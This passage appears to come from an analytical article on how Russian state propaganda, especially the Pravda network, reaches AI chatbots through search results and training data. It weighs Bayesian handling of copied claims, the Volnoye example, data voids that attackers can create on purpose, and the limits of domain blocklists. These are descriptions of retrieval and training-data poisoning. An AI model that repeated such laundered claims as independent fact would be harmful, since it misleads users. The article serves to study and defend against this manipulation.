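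Knowing that a source has a poor record on other topics helps only if the system also recognises copied claims and treats the copying sites as one source. If the system has learned that a Pravda site is right one time in ten, ACCU gives the site's lone claim a probability of 0.1. But if 50 such sites repeat the claim and the system counts them separately, the probability rises to 0.95.

Silence can also be evidence. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, but GDI says it never happened. Suppose the capture had a 50 percent chance beforehand, and the ministry would announce 90 percent of real captures but also 30 percent of those that didn't happen. Its announcement multiplies the odds by 3, raising the probability to 75 percent. Independent groups such as the Institute for the Study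 of War track the front line closely. If they would miss only 10 percent of real captures, their silence multiplies the odds by 0.1, lowering the probability to 23 percent.

Claude's answer followed roughly this reasoning. It attributed the claim to the ministry, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it couldn't find confirmation from independent monitors. Mistral was much less consistent, and its eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. A lack of independent coverage is evidence against a claim only when independent sources would normally report the event. For a supposed laboratory in Armenia, there may be no other coverage simply because nobody looked.

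Alyukov and colleagues take their result as evidence for data voids and against grooming, reasoning that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of questions. This is a good argument that volume alone can't change answers on well-covered topics. It is a weaker argument against manipulation in general, because an attacker who understood data voids would publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose. Their test shows where false sources have an effect, but we can't infer from it what the publishers intended.

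Demos looked for signs of intent in how the foundation's web pages were built. According to Miller, 98 percent of the pages Demos audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. But flyingpenguin points out that a standard plugin for WordPress, a popular website program, adds the same setting automatically, and that the setting also appears on Demos's own page about the report. If ordinary websites use the setting about as often as propaganda sites do, finding it barely changes the odds that a site was designed to fool AI.

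The post's other criticism is that Demos never checked whether the models found the stories by searching or learned them in training. Running the same questions with search turned off would help to separate the two, and so would looking at stories about recent events. For example, Russian media reported the supposed capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and the models described it in August or later, so they almost certainly found it by searching.

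### Exclusion lists

GDI suggests that AI companies block their systems from retrieving known propaganda sites. It tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Although the sample is too small to rule out a benefit, the test shows that removing the listed sites from the results doesn't necessarily remove their claims from the answers.

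Even if a developer blocks a network's domains, its claims can still arrive through other websites. NewsGuard notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that blocking all of them would still leave the state media and influencers it copies. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as references, so the sites' claims can reach a chatbot through a source that no developer would block. A blocklist would be even less complete as a filter for training data. Only 12 percent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news domain, so a filter that blocked all those domains would have missed the rest.

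Somebody also has to decide which sites belong on the list. Government sanctions lists have legal force and include the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but a new domain can appear long before a government acts. Ratings organisations can work faster. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network a trust score of 7.5 out of 100, and GDI has tested its own list. If they supplied the list, both would have an interest in audits that make the problem look serious. FDD wants AI companies to give state-controlled media less weight themselves, and federal purchasing rules to require transparency about which sources their models cite.

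One wrong entry could make an honest website disappear from several chatbots at once, no matter who keeps the list. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals would reduce that risk. A government with a say in the list would also be tempted to add its critics, so it would be safer for several organisations to keep separate lists and for developers to compare them.

Labelling a site is often better than hiding it. Claude could warn users about Volnoye because it had read the Russian reports and could see they all came from the same ministry. If an exclusion list had hidden the state media but missed a site that copied them, Claude might have taken the copy for an independent report. A search system could instead return the page with a note that the site belongs to a state-run network, and count the network as one source.

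Neither approach supplies the missing honest source. FDD points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. Some data voids therefore exist only because chatbots can't open the articles that would fill them, and AI companies could pay for access. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines flag queries that fall into a void, both for users and for the models that rely on search results. But newspapers will never report on every village that an army has not captured, so the most accurate answer to many questions about captured villages will be that only one side has made the claim.
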